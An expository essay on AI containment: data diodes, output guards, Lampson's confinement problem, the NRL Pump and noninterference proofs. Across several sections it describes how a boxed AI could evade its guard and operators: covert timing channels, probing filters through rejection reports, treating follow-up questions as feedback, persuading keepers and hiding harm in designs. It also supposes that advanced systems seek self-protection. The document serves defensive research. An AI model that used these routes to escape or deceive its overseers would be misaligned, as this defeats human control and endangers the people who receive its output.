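# Whether One-Way Channels and Output Guards Can Contain a Capable AI System

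## The boxed system, its output channel and the argument against it

AI containment, also called boxing or confinement, means running an AI system behind barriers that limit what it can reach and what can reach it. Developers have reason to want such barriers when they need to test a new system or use its work before they know what it can do or whether it will behave as intended. One proposal cuts the system off from every network and lets its results leave only through a one-way outbound connection, with a checkpoint at the far end. Critics argue that this output alone could still allow serious harm.

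### The arrangement

Suppose a company has an AI system that designs software and medicines, and runs it in a locked building with no ordinary network connection. This is a boxed system, meaning an AI system kept in isolation, whose operators choose and limit every connection it has to the outside. Before each run, the operators carry in a disk of problems, such as a controller to write for a hospital pump or a protein that a new drug should bind to. The answers leave through a one-way link, a connection that carries data in one direction only. A guard at the end of the link inspects each item and passes, changes or blocks it. The guard is a device or program, sometimes with a human reviewer, and each test or transformation it applies is a filter. One filter might reject files above a certain size, and another might compare a proposed compound with a list of known poisons. A team of engineers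 and chemists then installs the programs and synthesises the compounds. These people, and any machine that reads or runs the output, are the receivers.

A data diode is a link that hardware restricts to one direction. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) explains that a firewall does not qualify because an attacker who finds a flaw in its software could change its rules, whereas a diode has no physical means of sending anything backwards. The diode is meant to remove the return path, which is any route by which the sender learns what happened to what it sent. Acknowledgements, error messages and later questions can all be return paths. If the next disk of problems mentions that the fourth compound it proposed failed in the laboratory, the system has learned the result of its own output, even if the cable only carries data out.

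Air gaps, which physically separate a machine from all networks, run into the same difficulty, since most isolated machines still need to exchange some data. According to *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), air-gap research has converged on two working answers: inspecting the data at every transfer and listing every channel.

Governments use similar equipment between networks with different levels of secrecy. A security domain is a network or system under one security policy and one authority. A cross-domain solution is an approved product that moves data between domains, usually through guards and often over one-way links. Testers certify a particular release of the product on specified hardware. An official then accredits a single installation and accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safeguards.

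Some recent designs for AI come close to the example. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), would put a laboratory's model development on an air-gapped network. Smaller enclaves inside it would hold the machines with direct access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up most of a model's files. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a purpose-built hypervisor, the layer that controls a program's access to the machine beneath it. The AI model reaches disks, networks and other devices only through ports that separate processor cores monitor, so operators can record and alter everything that passes. The security vendor OPSWAT now promotes data diodes for containing AI, arguing that a software boundary may not hold against a capable model.

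### Three things containment might prevent

The first is theft or escape of the system's own files. Their size helps the defender, because large files take a long time to send over a slow link. BLOOM, an openly available language model, has 176 billion parameters, or 352 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending a copy over a link limited to 10 kilobits per second would take almost nine years. Thiergart and colleagues rely on this effect in their draft, where a physical limit on outbound bandwidth is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if other measures fail. They also count models that try to copy themselves out as a form of insider threat, but leave measures specific to that threat to later versions.

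The second is leakage of secrets the system holds, such as patient records in the data it works from. A secret may be short, so a bandwidth limit that protects the weights may do little to stop a single diagnosis from leaking.

The third is harm caused by what the system tells or gives people, such as a drug with a delayed toxic effect, a program with a dangerous fault, or advice that leads an operator to act recklessly. A 400-kilobyte program passes through the same 10-kilobit-per-second link in a little over five minutes.

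Security engineers would class the first two under confidentiality, which means keeping secrets from getting out, and the third under integrity, which means keeping untrustworthy data from influencing a system. The standard remedy for an integrity problem is to let nothing flow from the less trusted system to the more trusted one, but in the example that flow is the whole purpose of the arrangement.

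### Lampson's confinement problem

The theory behind containment grew out of the second aim. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner.

His examples run from the obvious to the obscure. The service might keep the data in its own memory until the owner next calls it, write them to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It might encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see. It might vary how heavily it uses the processor, so that another program on the same machine can read a signal in the slowdown. Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds:

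- Storage channels are files and other stored items that the service can write and an unconfined program can read.
- Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill.
- Covert channels are routes that nobody meant for communication at all, such as the load on the system. Later researchers worked out ways to measure how much they carry.

Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson judged it impractical because even an innocuous request to the operating system can leak information. His alternative for legitimate and covert channels was masking, in which the customer determines everything the confined program puts into them. The customer computes the bill from published prices, and the service may only accept or refuse it, as with an industrial purchase order. To mask the load, the operating system slows the program down or adds meaningless disk activity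 until the pattern matches what the customer specified. If this uses too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on the channel's capacity. Masking works only on known channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

A capacity limit also protects less than it appears to if the program can reason about what to send. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that a capable sender and receiver with enough shared knowledge could both work out which single fact would do the customer most damage. The channel then needs to carry only that fact, which might take one bit. An ordinary capacity limit still protects the customer where the harm is spread over many bits of a record. The argument is conceptual, and it assumes a cooperating party outside, so it applies more directly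 to leaked secrets than to a faulty medicine that nobody outside is expecting.

Lampson set the third aim aside at the start. He wrote that a service can injure its customer by leaking the customer's data, and that it also "may not perform as advertised". He saw no general technical solution to bad performance short of certifying the program, but thought this was the less serious problem because incorrect output gives the customer evidence for a claim. His reasoning assumes that the customer notices the fault and that compensation can repair the damage. His definition of confinement also lets the program send anything to its caller, which in the running example is the team, the party at risk.

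### How AI researchers took the problem over

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether people could create advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing leaks out. He concluded that a truly leakproof box is impossible, or at least pointless, because the system must affect us somehow to be of any use or interest. At a minimum we must observe it, and observing it lets information out. He added that a system far more intelligent than its keepers could probably persuade them to release it, so keepers should limit what it learns about them as well as what it sends. He still thought that, for early systems, even a leaky simulated world was almost certainly safer than a robot body. His argument establishes that a useful box emits information, and the five premises below supply the further steps from there to serious harm.

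*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) replied to Chalmers with a protocol meant to delay harm from the system while people benefited from it. The protocol relies on safe questions, which people could have answered on their own. For example, a scientist with two equally promising cures, each needing three years of work, might ask only which to test first. The answer fits in one bit, and a wrong answer wastes three years of work. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) later described limits on what a system can do as "at best temporary safety measures".

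Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, expanded a shorter 2016 paper and brought the subject closer to practical security work. They regarded containment as a tool for testing and "not a long-term solution", meant to hold a system while developers work on more durable properties, such as corrigibility, a disposition to help its makers correct it or at least not to resist them. Besides stopping data from leaving, a container must protect the tests and the monitoring equipment from tampering, which an air gap does not do. Researchers must also be willing to use it. It must keep working when one component has a flaw, because every major sandboxing product they examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years.

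The last requirement conflicts with the others, so the paper distinguishes three grades of containment. Light containment uses convenient tools such as virtual machines. Medium containment is modestly more burdensome, requiring, for instance, specialised hardware or live outside supervision. Heavy containment is for systems with superhuman ability and may limit output to a few yes-or-no answers. The paper predicts that competing developers would refuse this handicap. Babcock's slides, hosted by the AI safety institute MIRI, also rank outputs by risk, with publishing a result ranked as much riskier than showing it to the developers.

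### The argument in five premises

1. The system must choose part of any useful output. "Choose" implies nothing about wishes. Many different answers would satisfy the request, and the computation inside the box settles which one comes out. Lampson's customer can work out the bill unaided, so masking costs the customer nothing. The chemists cannot work out the compound, which is why they have the system.

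2. Removing the return path does not remove that choice. The selection happens before anything enters the link. A diode keeps the system from learning how a design fared, but the system may already hold a great deal of chemistry, programming and psychology from its training.

3. No guard can pass all useful output and block all harmful output. Some harms show only in use, or only after years. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, borrows a case from the novelist Stanisław Lem in which an AI alters the composition of toothpaste so as to lower human fertility over the long term. There are also proofs that no algorithm can settle the general question of harm for every possible program. A stricter guard blocks more of the dangerous items and more of the valuable ones with them.

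4. The guard must itself process hostile data. To inspect a file it has to open and interpret it, so its own software joins the attack surface, the set of points at which an adversary's data or actions can affect a system. Mickens and colleagues want a mathematical proof that their hypervisor is free of common programming faults. The component that decides whether a model is misbehaving stays a black box in their design, and the design has to trust it.

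5. Someone or something outside acts on what gets through. The engineers install the program, and it then runs with whatever connections they give it. The compound goes into a patient. A reader may be persuaded by a report, as players have been in role-played games where a person acts the part of a boxed AI asking for release.

If all five hold, the output channel alone can be enough to cause serious harm, even if the diode stays intact and no file leaves the building. It does not follow that a given system would select harmful output, either deliberately or by mistake. Babcock and colleagues derive a motive from the thesis that almost any goal leads an advanced system to seek resources and protect itself. They add that even if the thesis is false, it still serves as an upper limit on how hard containment could be.

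### The case for layers

Security engineers rarely require a barrier to be perfect. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that perfect containment may never exist, but point out that even a superintelligent system would be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Safeguards built on those limits might "deny, delay, and expose" malicious actions. Each layer would block some attacks and make others slower or easier to notice. Trying to persuade people would also be risky for the system, since a failed attempt could reveal what it was doing, and requiring several people to approve an action would make persuasion harder. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present these ideas as a hypothesis to test.

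Turchin calculates that thirty independent safeguards that each fail 90 per cent of the time would all fail together about 4 per cent of the time. A system that answers 1,000 questions, with one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophic error on each, has roughly a 90 per cent chance of finishing without one. These failure rates are assumptions. The first calculation also does not hold if one weakness defeats many safeguards at once, and a capable adversary would look for such a weakness. Turchin expects layered safeguards to contain a system of about human ability in limited use, but not a superintelligence.

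The claim for containment therefore covers only a particular system, on a particular task, for a particular time. If the company asks only for pump controllers, writes the specification itself and discards every program its engineers cannot fully check, the guard no longer has to let through every useful output. Operators can also tighten the isolation as they learn more. The *Guillotine* design has six levels of isolation, and the third closes every port but leaves the model's processors powered so that people can examine its memory. Someone who defends containment on these terms can accept most of the five premises and still run the system if the remaining risk is small enough for the task.

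## What a one-way link guarantees

A data diode guarantees that nothing on the receiving side can reach the sender through the link. Even with this guarantee, the sender still chooses what to send, which is the second premise. If the sender is a boxed AI system, the diode therefore helps contain it only to the extent that the system needs replies, and only if replies can't reach it some other way.

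### How a diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic connection has a light source and a light detector at each end. A diode removes or disables the detector at the sending end and the source at the receiving end. *Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode* (Fernández Otero, 2024), written for the evaluators who certify the product, describes a commercial version. Its sending module can emit laser light but not sense it, and its receiving module cannot emit light.

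A data diode can be built from ordinary parts. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten built one from two network converters and a fibre splitter for about $70, while commercial products can cost more than $100,000. They covered the receiver's transmitting port with electrical tape. The sending converter will not transmit until it detects incoming light, so they used the splitter to feed some of its own light back to it.

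*Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) says a diode has an advantage over a firewall because physical law keeps its data moving one way, while a firewall relies on digital logic that an attacker might alter. In its guide *Cross-Domain Solutions*, the vendor Waterfall Security warns that products sold as "unidirectional firewalls" usually restrict only which side may open a connection, so even without an attack, data travels both ways once the connection is open.

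Poor construction or maintenance can still make a hardware link two-way. Waterfall Security advises against making a diode by cutting wires in a copper network cable, because many devices then negotiate a two-way connection over the remaining wires. A technician fixing a fault may also replace the altered cable with a normal one. Both problems are reasons to inspect the equipment, but neither lets a program inside the box reverse a sound optical link by sending data over it.

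### Sending without confirmation

Most network software depends on replies. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web and file traffic, the receiver acknowledges what arrives and the sender resends whatever is lost. No acknowledgement can return across a diode, so programs use UDP, a simpler protocol that sends packets without waiting for a reply. The sender also cannot look up the receiver's hardware address, since that requires a reply, so Story and den Besten had to enter it by hand.

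They measured the resulting loss by repeatedly sending a billion bits of random data. With netcat, a common general-purpose tool, 93.89 per cent of 10,000 transfers arrived intact. In tests of their own minimal program, the optical link itself lost very few packets, and almost all the loss occurred because the receiving software read them too slowly. Slowing the transfer did not always help, and in one single-threaded configuration, a cap of 500 megabits per second cut the success rate from 99.61 to 32.62 per cent.

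Engineers compensate for lost data with repetition and error correction, which adds enough redundant data for the receiver to reconstruct missing pieces. Because losses came in clusters, Story and den Besten's finished program sends packets in groups of 100 and then repeats each group. It finishes by sending a digest, a short value computed from all the data, which lets the receiver check whether the transfer succeeded. The sender does not learn the result, so if the check fails, someone on the receiving side has to ask for another copy, and that request is a return path.

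Practical products also need proxies, programs on each side that stand in for the computer across the link. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *unidirectional gateway* as one-way hardware combined with software that replicates databases and emulates servers. In Waterfall Security's example, the sending software queries a database every second for changes and sends them through the link. Software on the far side updates a copy, which users there can query normally. The original database receives ordinary replies from the nearby proxy, but these show only that the proxy has the data.

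### The NRL Pump

Some senders need confirmation that their data has arrived safely before they delete it. The best-studied compromise is the Pump, which researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) designed to carry messages from an ordinary network, called Low, to a secret one, called High. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) starts from two simpler methods. Low can write messages into High's memory, or High can collect messages that Low has stored for it. Low gets no confirmation that High has the message in either case, so it may delete a message too soon or keep sending after High has crashed.

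Acknowledgements solve this, but their timing carries information even if every one of them contains the same word. Suppose a hostile program on the secret network controls when High acknowledges each message. It can reply quickly to send a zero and slowly to send a one, and a cooperating program on Low can read the secret from the delays. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described.

The Pump stands between the two networks and breaks the direct connection between High's behaviour and Low's waiting time:

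1. Low sends a message and keeps a copy.
2. The Pump stores the message in a buffer, waits for a random delay and sends Low an acknowledgement. Low can now delete its copy.
3. Separately, the Pump forwards the message to High and keeps it in the buffer until High acknowledges it.
4. The Pump keeps a moving average of High's recent response times and uses it to set the average length of the random delays.

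The fourth step keeps the buffer from filling up. If Low received acknowledgements much faster than High accepted messages, the buffer would eventually fill. Low would then have to wait for High to remove a message, so High would again control the timing. Acknowledgements much slower than High's pace would be safe but would leave the equipment idle.

Kang and Moskowitz draw the delays from an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones are rare but have no maximum. If the delays had a known maximum, High could signal clearly by making Low wait longer than that. In practice the Pump needs a time limit, but it can be very long.

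They also calculate how much could leak without these measures. If θ is the shortest time in which High can trigger an acknowledgement, and High can choose between delays of θ and 2θ, then the number of different sequences that fit into a time k satisfies the Fibonacci recurrence, N(k) = N(k − θ) + N(k − 2θ). This gives a capacity of about 0.69/θ bits per unit of time, which rises towards 1/θ as High gets more delays to choose from. Since θ cannot be shorter than O, the fixed overhead of one acknowledgement, the worst case is 1/O.

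With the moving average and random delays, the published bound falls to 1/(nO), where n is the number of messages the buffer holds. If an acknowledgement takes 10 milliseconds and the buffer holds 100 messages, the bound drops from 100 bits per second to one. At that rate, about 10 kilobytes could still leak in a day. Kang and Moskowitz judged that the bound should also hold for signals sent through the moving average itself, but they did not give a complete analysis of that case.

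Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2010), in *Directed information and the NRL network pump*, modelled the Pump in certain situations as a communication system with feedback. Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues (1997), in *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, had called the Pump very hard to analyse and proposed an alternative that sets the maximum leak in advance. Their Quantized Pump sends exactly one bit back every T seconds to signal whether the sending side should raise or lower its data rate, so the leak cannot exceed 1/T bits per second. One version matches the throughput of an ordinary store-and-forward device, but its buffer must grow with the square of the maximum data rate. Another needs a buffer that grows only in proportion to that rate, but loses 55 per cent of the throughput.

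Some leakage comes from ordinary administration. Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997), in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*, point out that the networked version of the Pump tells Low when a connection fails, and that a hostile program could cause failures on purpose. Their design enforces a minimum time between reconnections and records connections that fail often. They conclude that no device with realistic functions can eliminate all covert communication from High to Low.

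A low rate may also be the wrong measure of safety, especially for a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang, in *Covert Channels*, argue that analyzing capacity alone is not enough. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (2015) instead models a case in which High holds one secret bit, and calculates the highest probability that Low can work out that bit from the timing of its acknowledgements.

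For a boxed AI the roles are different, because the system is the sender and its operators are not trying to signal to it, though they may do so by accident. For example, if an acknowledgement arrives only after an engineer has opened a file, the system can tell when someone is reading its work.

### Which side the link protects

Organisations install diodes in both directions, and the direction determines who benefits.

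| Arrangement | Direction of data | What the link protects | Suspected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret network that imports public data | In | The receiver's secrets | Hostile software on the receiving side |
| Industrial plant that reports its readings | Out | The sender's controls | Intruders on the receiving side |
| Boxed AI that delivers answers | Out | The sender, from outside interference | The sender |

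A classified network can take in news reports or security alerts with little risk that its own files will leave through the diode. A nuclear plant can send temperature and pressure readings to its office network without letting anyone there operate a valve. In both cases, the untrusted party is on the receiving side of the diode, which has no light source for sending data back.

The boxed AI is wired like the plant, with a diode that only lets data out, but here the possible threat is the sender. The diode keeps outsiders from using the link to tamper with the AI or operate it remotely, which is useful if the laboratory also fears hackers. It doesn't stop the system's secrets from getting out or protect the people who receive its answers.

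Fernández Otero's document covers this case, since one of its threats is an attack by someone on the sending network against a machine on the receiving network. It claims only that one-way flow "mitigates the majority of attacks" of this kind, because most need feedback from the target. Its claim about attacks in the other direction is stronger, because no data can travel back. It gives no figures, and its reasoning applies to attacks on computers, not to a harmful compound, which can hurt a patient without any feedback.

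### What an adversary loses without replies

Someone who breaks into a computer network usually works interactively, trying something, reading the error message and trying something else. Once they control a machine, they send it further instructions. A diode makes this much harder. GCSB, New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, notes in its security manual for government that a diode forces incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, so an attacker cannot easily use the same path to launch an attack and to carry information out.

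If the boxed system from the earlier example wrote a hostile pump controller, it could not use the link to find out which pump the hospital owns, adjust the program after installation or see whether the engineers had rejected it. It also could not learn the guard's rules by submitting variations and watching which ones passed, unless the guard or its operators reported rejections to it. Even reports that gave no reason would let it test the filters.

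A one-way link still allows harm that works on the first attempt, because a faulty controller or a slow-acting poison needs no further contact with the boxed system. If the system writes a program and engineers connect that program to a network, the program can also receive replies, even though the system cannot.

How much the lack of feedback limits the system depends on how well it can work without testing. Human engineers rarely get a complicated design right the first time, and a system that cannot see results has the same difficulty. But the company bought the system because it expects useful answers. If its designs work without many rounds of correction, the lack of feedback is also a weaker defence against harmful designs. Hiding harm inside a working product is harder still, since the product must also do its job well enough for the engineers to use it.

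Repetition can partly replace feedback, as it does in Story and den Besten's software. If one harmful design would be enough, a system that delivers a thousand designs does not need feedback on which one will cause harm. Operators can limit how many items leave the box, but this also reduces useful work.

### How the next question becomes a reply

So far the system has received nothing after sending its answers, but people who use a design usually come back with questions. Suppose the engineers test a pump controller, find that it stops when the battery runs low, and put a request for a correction on the next disk. This request gives the system detailed feedback even though the diode is intact. It shows that the engineers took the program seriously enough to test it and that their tests included a low battery, and it may also suggest that they found nothing else wrong.

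Even a question that never mentions the earlier answer can be informative. If the operators choose the next disk from eight prepared in advance, their choice can convey up to three bits, and 20 such choices can convey up to 60. A page of free text can convey thousands. By comparison, the Pump was carefully designed to limit what a sender could learn from the timing of an acknowledgement.

Replies can also arrive through ordinary data. If the disk includes an updated register of drug trials, the system may find its own compound there. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) therefore requires a container to prevent unintended input channels as well as unintended output channels.

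Waterfall Security describes a military logistics centre with a similar but intentional loop. One gateway brings shipment records into the secret network. The centre's requests for new shipments leave through a second gateway after a filter and a human aide check them for secrets. When a supplier acts on a request, the shipment appears in the records, so the centre learns what became of its request. Together, the two one-way gateways form a two-way channel.

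People may also add a return path for convenience. To automate their trials, Story and den Besten ran an ordinary network cable alongside the diode so that the sending computer could control the receiving one. This was sensible in an experiment on packet loss, but it would defeat the purpose of a diode in service. Fernández Otero therefore lists as an assumption that the diode is the only channel between the two networks, and the customer has to ensure that this is true. A team that carries results back on a disk also breaks this assumption.

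The operators can reduce what they send back. If they write the full list of questions before they see any answers, and never change its order or timing, the questions reveal nothing about how the answers fared, but the operators can't follow up on a promising result. As a compromise, they could apply the principle of the Quantized Pump and decide beforehand how much to return, such as one of two standard instructions at a fixed time each week. They would have to keep any other information about the outcome off the disks.

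### Single use, reset and continuous operation

How much the system can do with a reply also depends on what it remembers.

In single use, the operators give a copy of the system one problem, take one answer and never run that copy again. The copy cannot learn what happened to its work, so the link is one-way for that copy. The operators must correct any faults themselves or start again with a new copy. A later version of the system can still learn how earlier designs performed if developers train it on reports about them.

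With a reset, the operators restore the system to the same saved state before each question. This works best when the questions are unrelated, such as a request for a pump controller followed by one about a protein, because the second run contains no trace of the first. A reset offers less when the operators want a correction, because they have to give the restored copy the old program and a description of its fault. The copy then has its predecessor's output and the operators' reaction to it, which is the relevant part of the memory that the reset erased.

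In continuous operation, the system keeps its memory, and each new question can serve as a reply to its earlier answers. Over months it could try different approaches, learn which kinds of design the engineers accept, and adapt its writing to particular readers. It could also persuade them through dialogue. The exchange is slower than a network connection, perhaps one round a day, and a person can withhold information or stop at each round. These advantages over an open connection depend on how the operators handle the questions, which the diode does not control.

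## What information-flow models can prove about a guarded channel

Operators who rely on a guard need to know that everything leaving the box passes through it. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have developed mathematical models of how information moves between the parts of a system, and they have proved that some real software conforms to them. Researchers can use these models to state precisely the first premise, that a useful system must choose part of its output, and to prove that no path goes around the guard. The models help much less with the third premise, which concerns what the guard lets through.

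### Secrecy rules and integrity rules

The early models came out of US military work on classified data, which Landwehr (1981) surveyed for the Naval Research Laboratory. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation published the best-known one in 1973. They gave every program and every file a level of secrecy and applied two rules:

- No reading up: a program may read only files at or below its own level.
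- No writing down: a program may write only to files at or above its own level.

The ban on reading up follows ordinary practice with paper documents. The ban on writing down guards against hostile software. If someone with a secret clearance unknowingly runs a hostile program, the program can read secret files but cannot copy them into public ones.

Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules in 1977 to protect integrity. His levels rank programs and files by trustworthiness. A program may not read files less trustworthy than itself or write to files more trustworthy than itself.

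Suppose the boxed system holds no secrets and designs pump controllers from published standards. Bell and LaPadula's rules allow all its output to leave, but Biba's rules bar that output from a hospital pump, because the pump needs more trustworthy software than an untested AI system can supply. Adding patient records to the box would create a secrecy problem too. The company could solve that by removing the records, but the integrity problem lasts as long as anyone uses the output.

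Most experience with guards concerns secrecy. A typical guard checks documents leaving a classified network for classified material, and the documents were written by mostly honest employees. A boxed AI system's guard has to determine whether a program written by the untrusted AI is safe to run. Guards that scan incoming files for malware are a closer match. *Above and Beyond seL4 Noninterference and Binary Verification* (2013), a set of slides from the Australian research centre NICTA, uses the example of a system with a malware filter between the internet and a work network.

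Covert channels matter for integrity too. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, point out that an untrustworthy program might use a covert channel to contaminate data that it cannot change openly. For example, if a computer outside the box restarts whenever the link has been silent for an hour, the system can cause a restart by sending nothing, which leaves the guard nothing to inspect.

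Rules about reading and writing also depend on how those operations are defined. Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) describes two weaknesses in Bell and LaPadula's model. Bell and LaPadula never defined reading and writing by their effects, so a designer could swap the two meanings and still follow the rules as written. They also left the system's access tables out of the set of protected files, and two of the operations they published for changing those tables let information leak. Steven Lipner had raised a related difficulty in 1975. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, he thought the rules could deal with stored data but that closing covert channels might be impossible on shared hardware.

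### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, avoided these difficulties by defining security in terms of what each party can observe. Under their definition, a box does not interfere with people outside it if deleting the box's actions from the record of everything that happened, then running the machine again, would not change what those people observe. This must hold for every possible record.

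Rushby writes this in symbols. A history α is a sequence of actions, and a policy lists which parties may influence which others. If a party v performs an action a after the history α, it receives the output test(α, a). The function purge(α, v) deletes from α every action by a party that may not influence v. The machine is secure if, for every history α and every action a by any party v,

test(α, a) = test(purge(α, v), a).

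Each action is like an experiment in which v tries to find out whether the deleted actions happened. The formula contains no levels, so it covers both secrecy, where the forbidden influence comes from a party with secrets, and integrity, where it comes from an untrusted party.

Lampson's masked bill nearly meets this standard, since the confined program can refuse the bill but cannot change its contents.

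### A machine with three parts

A very small machine shows what happens to a guarded channel under this definition. It has two storage cells, an outbox and a tray, which both start at 0. Numbers stand for designs, and there are three parties:

- Box performs write(x), which puts the number x in the outbox.
- Guard performs check, which copies the number from the outbox to the tray if it passes a filter and otherwise leaves the tray alone.
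- Outside performs read, which outputs the number in the tray.

The policy allows Box to influence Guard (Box → Guard) and Guard to influence Outside (Guard → Outside). It does not allow Box to influence Outside (Box ↛ Outside), and it forbids any flow in the reverse direction.

Suppose the number 7 passes the filter. After the history write(7) followed by check, Outside reads 7. Deleting Box's action leaves only check, and Outside reads 0. The results differ, so the machine violates noninterference even though the guard worked as intended.

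Better engineering cannot remove the violation. If Outside would read the same number with all of Box's actions deleted, it could get that number without the box. Any output that is useful because of something the box worked out must therefore violate noninterference. This formalizes the first premise.

The result is also modest. A system that answers one yes-or-no question and a system that sends a million lines of code both violate the property, and telling them apart requires measuring how many bits get through. A violation also shows only that the box has influence, which is true even of a box that correctly adds two numbers.

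### Influence only through the guard

Changing the policy to allow Box → Outside would remove the violation, but the policy would then also allow a cable running straight from the box to the hospital. Rushby uses an encryption device to explain the difficulty. Readable messages enter on the device's Red side and leave for a public network on its Black side. An encryption unit scrambles the body of each message, but the network needs a readable address to deliver it, so the address travels through a separate component called the Bypass. Banning all influence from Red to Black would stop the device from working, but allowing all of it would let whole messages out unencrypted.

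The designers want a policy that lets Red influence Black only through the encryption unit or the Bypass. Policies like this are *intransitive* because allowing A to influence B and B to influence C does not allow A to influence C directly.

To make such a policy provable, Rushby replaces purge with a function, ipurge(α, v), that deletes fewer actions. It keeps an action if a chain of later actions, each by a party that the previous party may influence, connects it to v. In the three-part machine, it deletes one of Box's actions only if Guard does not act afterwards. The security condition otherwise stays the same.

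| History | Outside reads | With all of Box's actions deleted | With only the actions Guard did not follow deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| write(7) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| write(7), check | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| write(7), check, write(9) | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The last column matches what Outside reads in every row, so these histories all satisfy the intransitive version. If a technician adds a shortcut that makes read show the outbox whenever the tray holds 0, Outside reads 7 after write(7), although Guard has not acted. Deleting Box's action changes the result to 0, so the shortcut violates the intransitive condition.

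A proof has to cover every possible history, and there is no limit to how long a history can be. Rushby's *unwinding theorem* replaces this task with conditions on single steps. For the three-part machine, they come to the following:

1. Outside's output depends only on the tray.
2. Box's action does not change the tray, and Guard's action does not change anything that Box can see.
3. When Guard acts, the new contents of the tray depend only on the old contents and on what Guard can see.

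The second condition also covers return paths inside the machine. If check emptied the outbox and Box could see inside it, Box would learn when the guard had acted. The intransitive theorem differs from the ordinary one in the third condition. The ordinary theorem requires the new contents of the tray to depend only on its old contents, and a guard that copies anything from the outbox cannot meet that requirement.

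Researchers found this theory hard to get right. Goguen and Meseguer first tried to handle intermediaries in 1982, but recognised two years later that their attempt was incorrect. Rushby adopted a definition that Thomas Haigh and William Young published later, but argued that their unwinding theorem was wrong or of little use. Given this record, he had a computer program check his own proof.

The definition has also drawn criticism. It requires the guard to act between a box's action and any effect of that action outside, but it doesn't require the guard to have the information that gets out. Suppose two boxes each send an item to the same guard. A machine can satisfy the definition even if people outside learn which box acted first and the guard never had that information. Anyone who relies on such a proof should therefore check that it also shows that information from the boxes gets out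 only if the guard has received it.

### Why a bad guard passes the same test

Suppose 13 represents a poison, and consider three guards for the small machine: one passes every number except 13, one passes every number, and one passes only 13. All three satisfy the intransitive condition, because nothing reaches the tray until the guard has acted. A proof that influence passes only through the guard is therefore as valid for the guard that passes only the poison as for the one that blocks it.

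The encryption device has the same limitation. If a hostile program on the Red side hid part of a message in the address, the Bypass could send that part out unencrypted without breaking the policy. Rushby writes in a footnote that it is "a separate problem to specify what those components must do".

The property would still hold if hostile data exploited a flaw in the guard's software, which is the danger behind the fourth premise. The box would then in effect control the guard's actions, but they would still count as the guard's. The proof would therefore remain correct even though the filter no longer worked.

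Designers can get more from the same mathematics by splitting the guard into stages. Suppose one component opens each file and rewrites it in a simple format, and a separate component checks the result. If the policy permits only Box → Rewriter → Checker → Outside, a proof can establish that nothing skips a stage. A file that took over the rewriter would still have to get past the checker, which never sees the original. Earl Boebert and Richard Kain proposed such arrangements in 1985, calling them *assured pipelines*, and Rushby wrote his theory partly to give them a formal basis. The gain depends on the stages failing for different reasons. Splitting the guard does not help when a harmful design is in an ordinary file that every stage handles correctly.

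### Authorised release

The guard is an example of authorised release, a deliberate exception to a no-flow rule made through a trusted component. Programming researchers usually call this declassification. Many ordinary programs need it. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, give the example of a login program, which has to reveal something about the stored password each time it accepts or rejects a guess. The designer wants it to reveal only whether the guess matches.

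Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands, who reviewed the research on declassification in the 2000s, sorted its policies by four questions.

| Question | Ordinary example | Possible rule for the boxed system |
|---|---|---|
| What may leave? | The result of a password comparison | A compound's structure and dose, with no free text |
| Who may release it? | The owner of the data | Two engineers, who must both approve |
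| Where may the release happen? | In a designated program | At the guard |
| When may it happen? | After the buyer has paid | After six months of laboratory tests |

Proving intransitive noninterference shows only where information can leave a system. A company that has proved this may still have no rule about what leaves or who approves it. Rules about who approves a release, and where and when it happens, are easier to enforce than rules about what it contains, because a machine can count signatures or days without understanding the design. A rule about what may leave can exclude whole kinds of content, such as persuasive text, but if it allows any structure and dose, the system still chooses the compound.

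Answering Sabelfeld and Sands's questions does not show whether an attacker can steer a permitted release. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers addressed this in 2001 with *robust declassification*, which requires that an attacker cannot control whether a release happens or what it contains. Shmatikov illustrates it with a program that releases Alice's data if the variable Paid equals 10. Anyone who can change Paid can trigger the release, so Alice needs to trust the variable's value as well as the program.

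This requirement is difficult to apply to the boxed system because the box writes the item to be released. Operators can keep the filter's rules, the approval records and the release schedule where the box cannot write to them, and can prove that the box does not interfere with them. But the box still controls what the release contains, and because the filter's decision depends on the contents, the box also influences whether the release happens. A guard that ignored the contents would remove this second kind of influence, but it would no longer be filtering.

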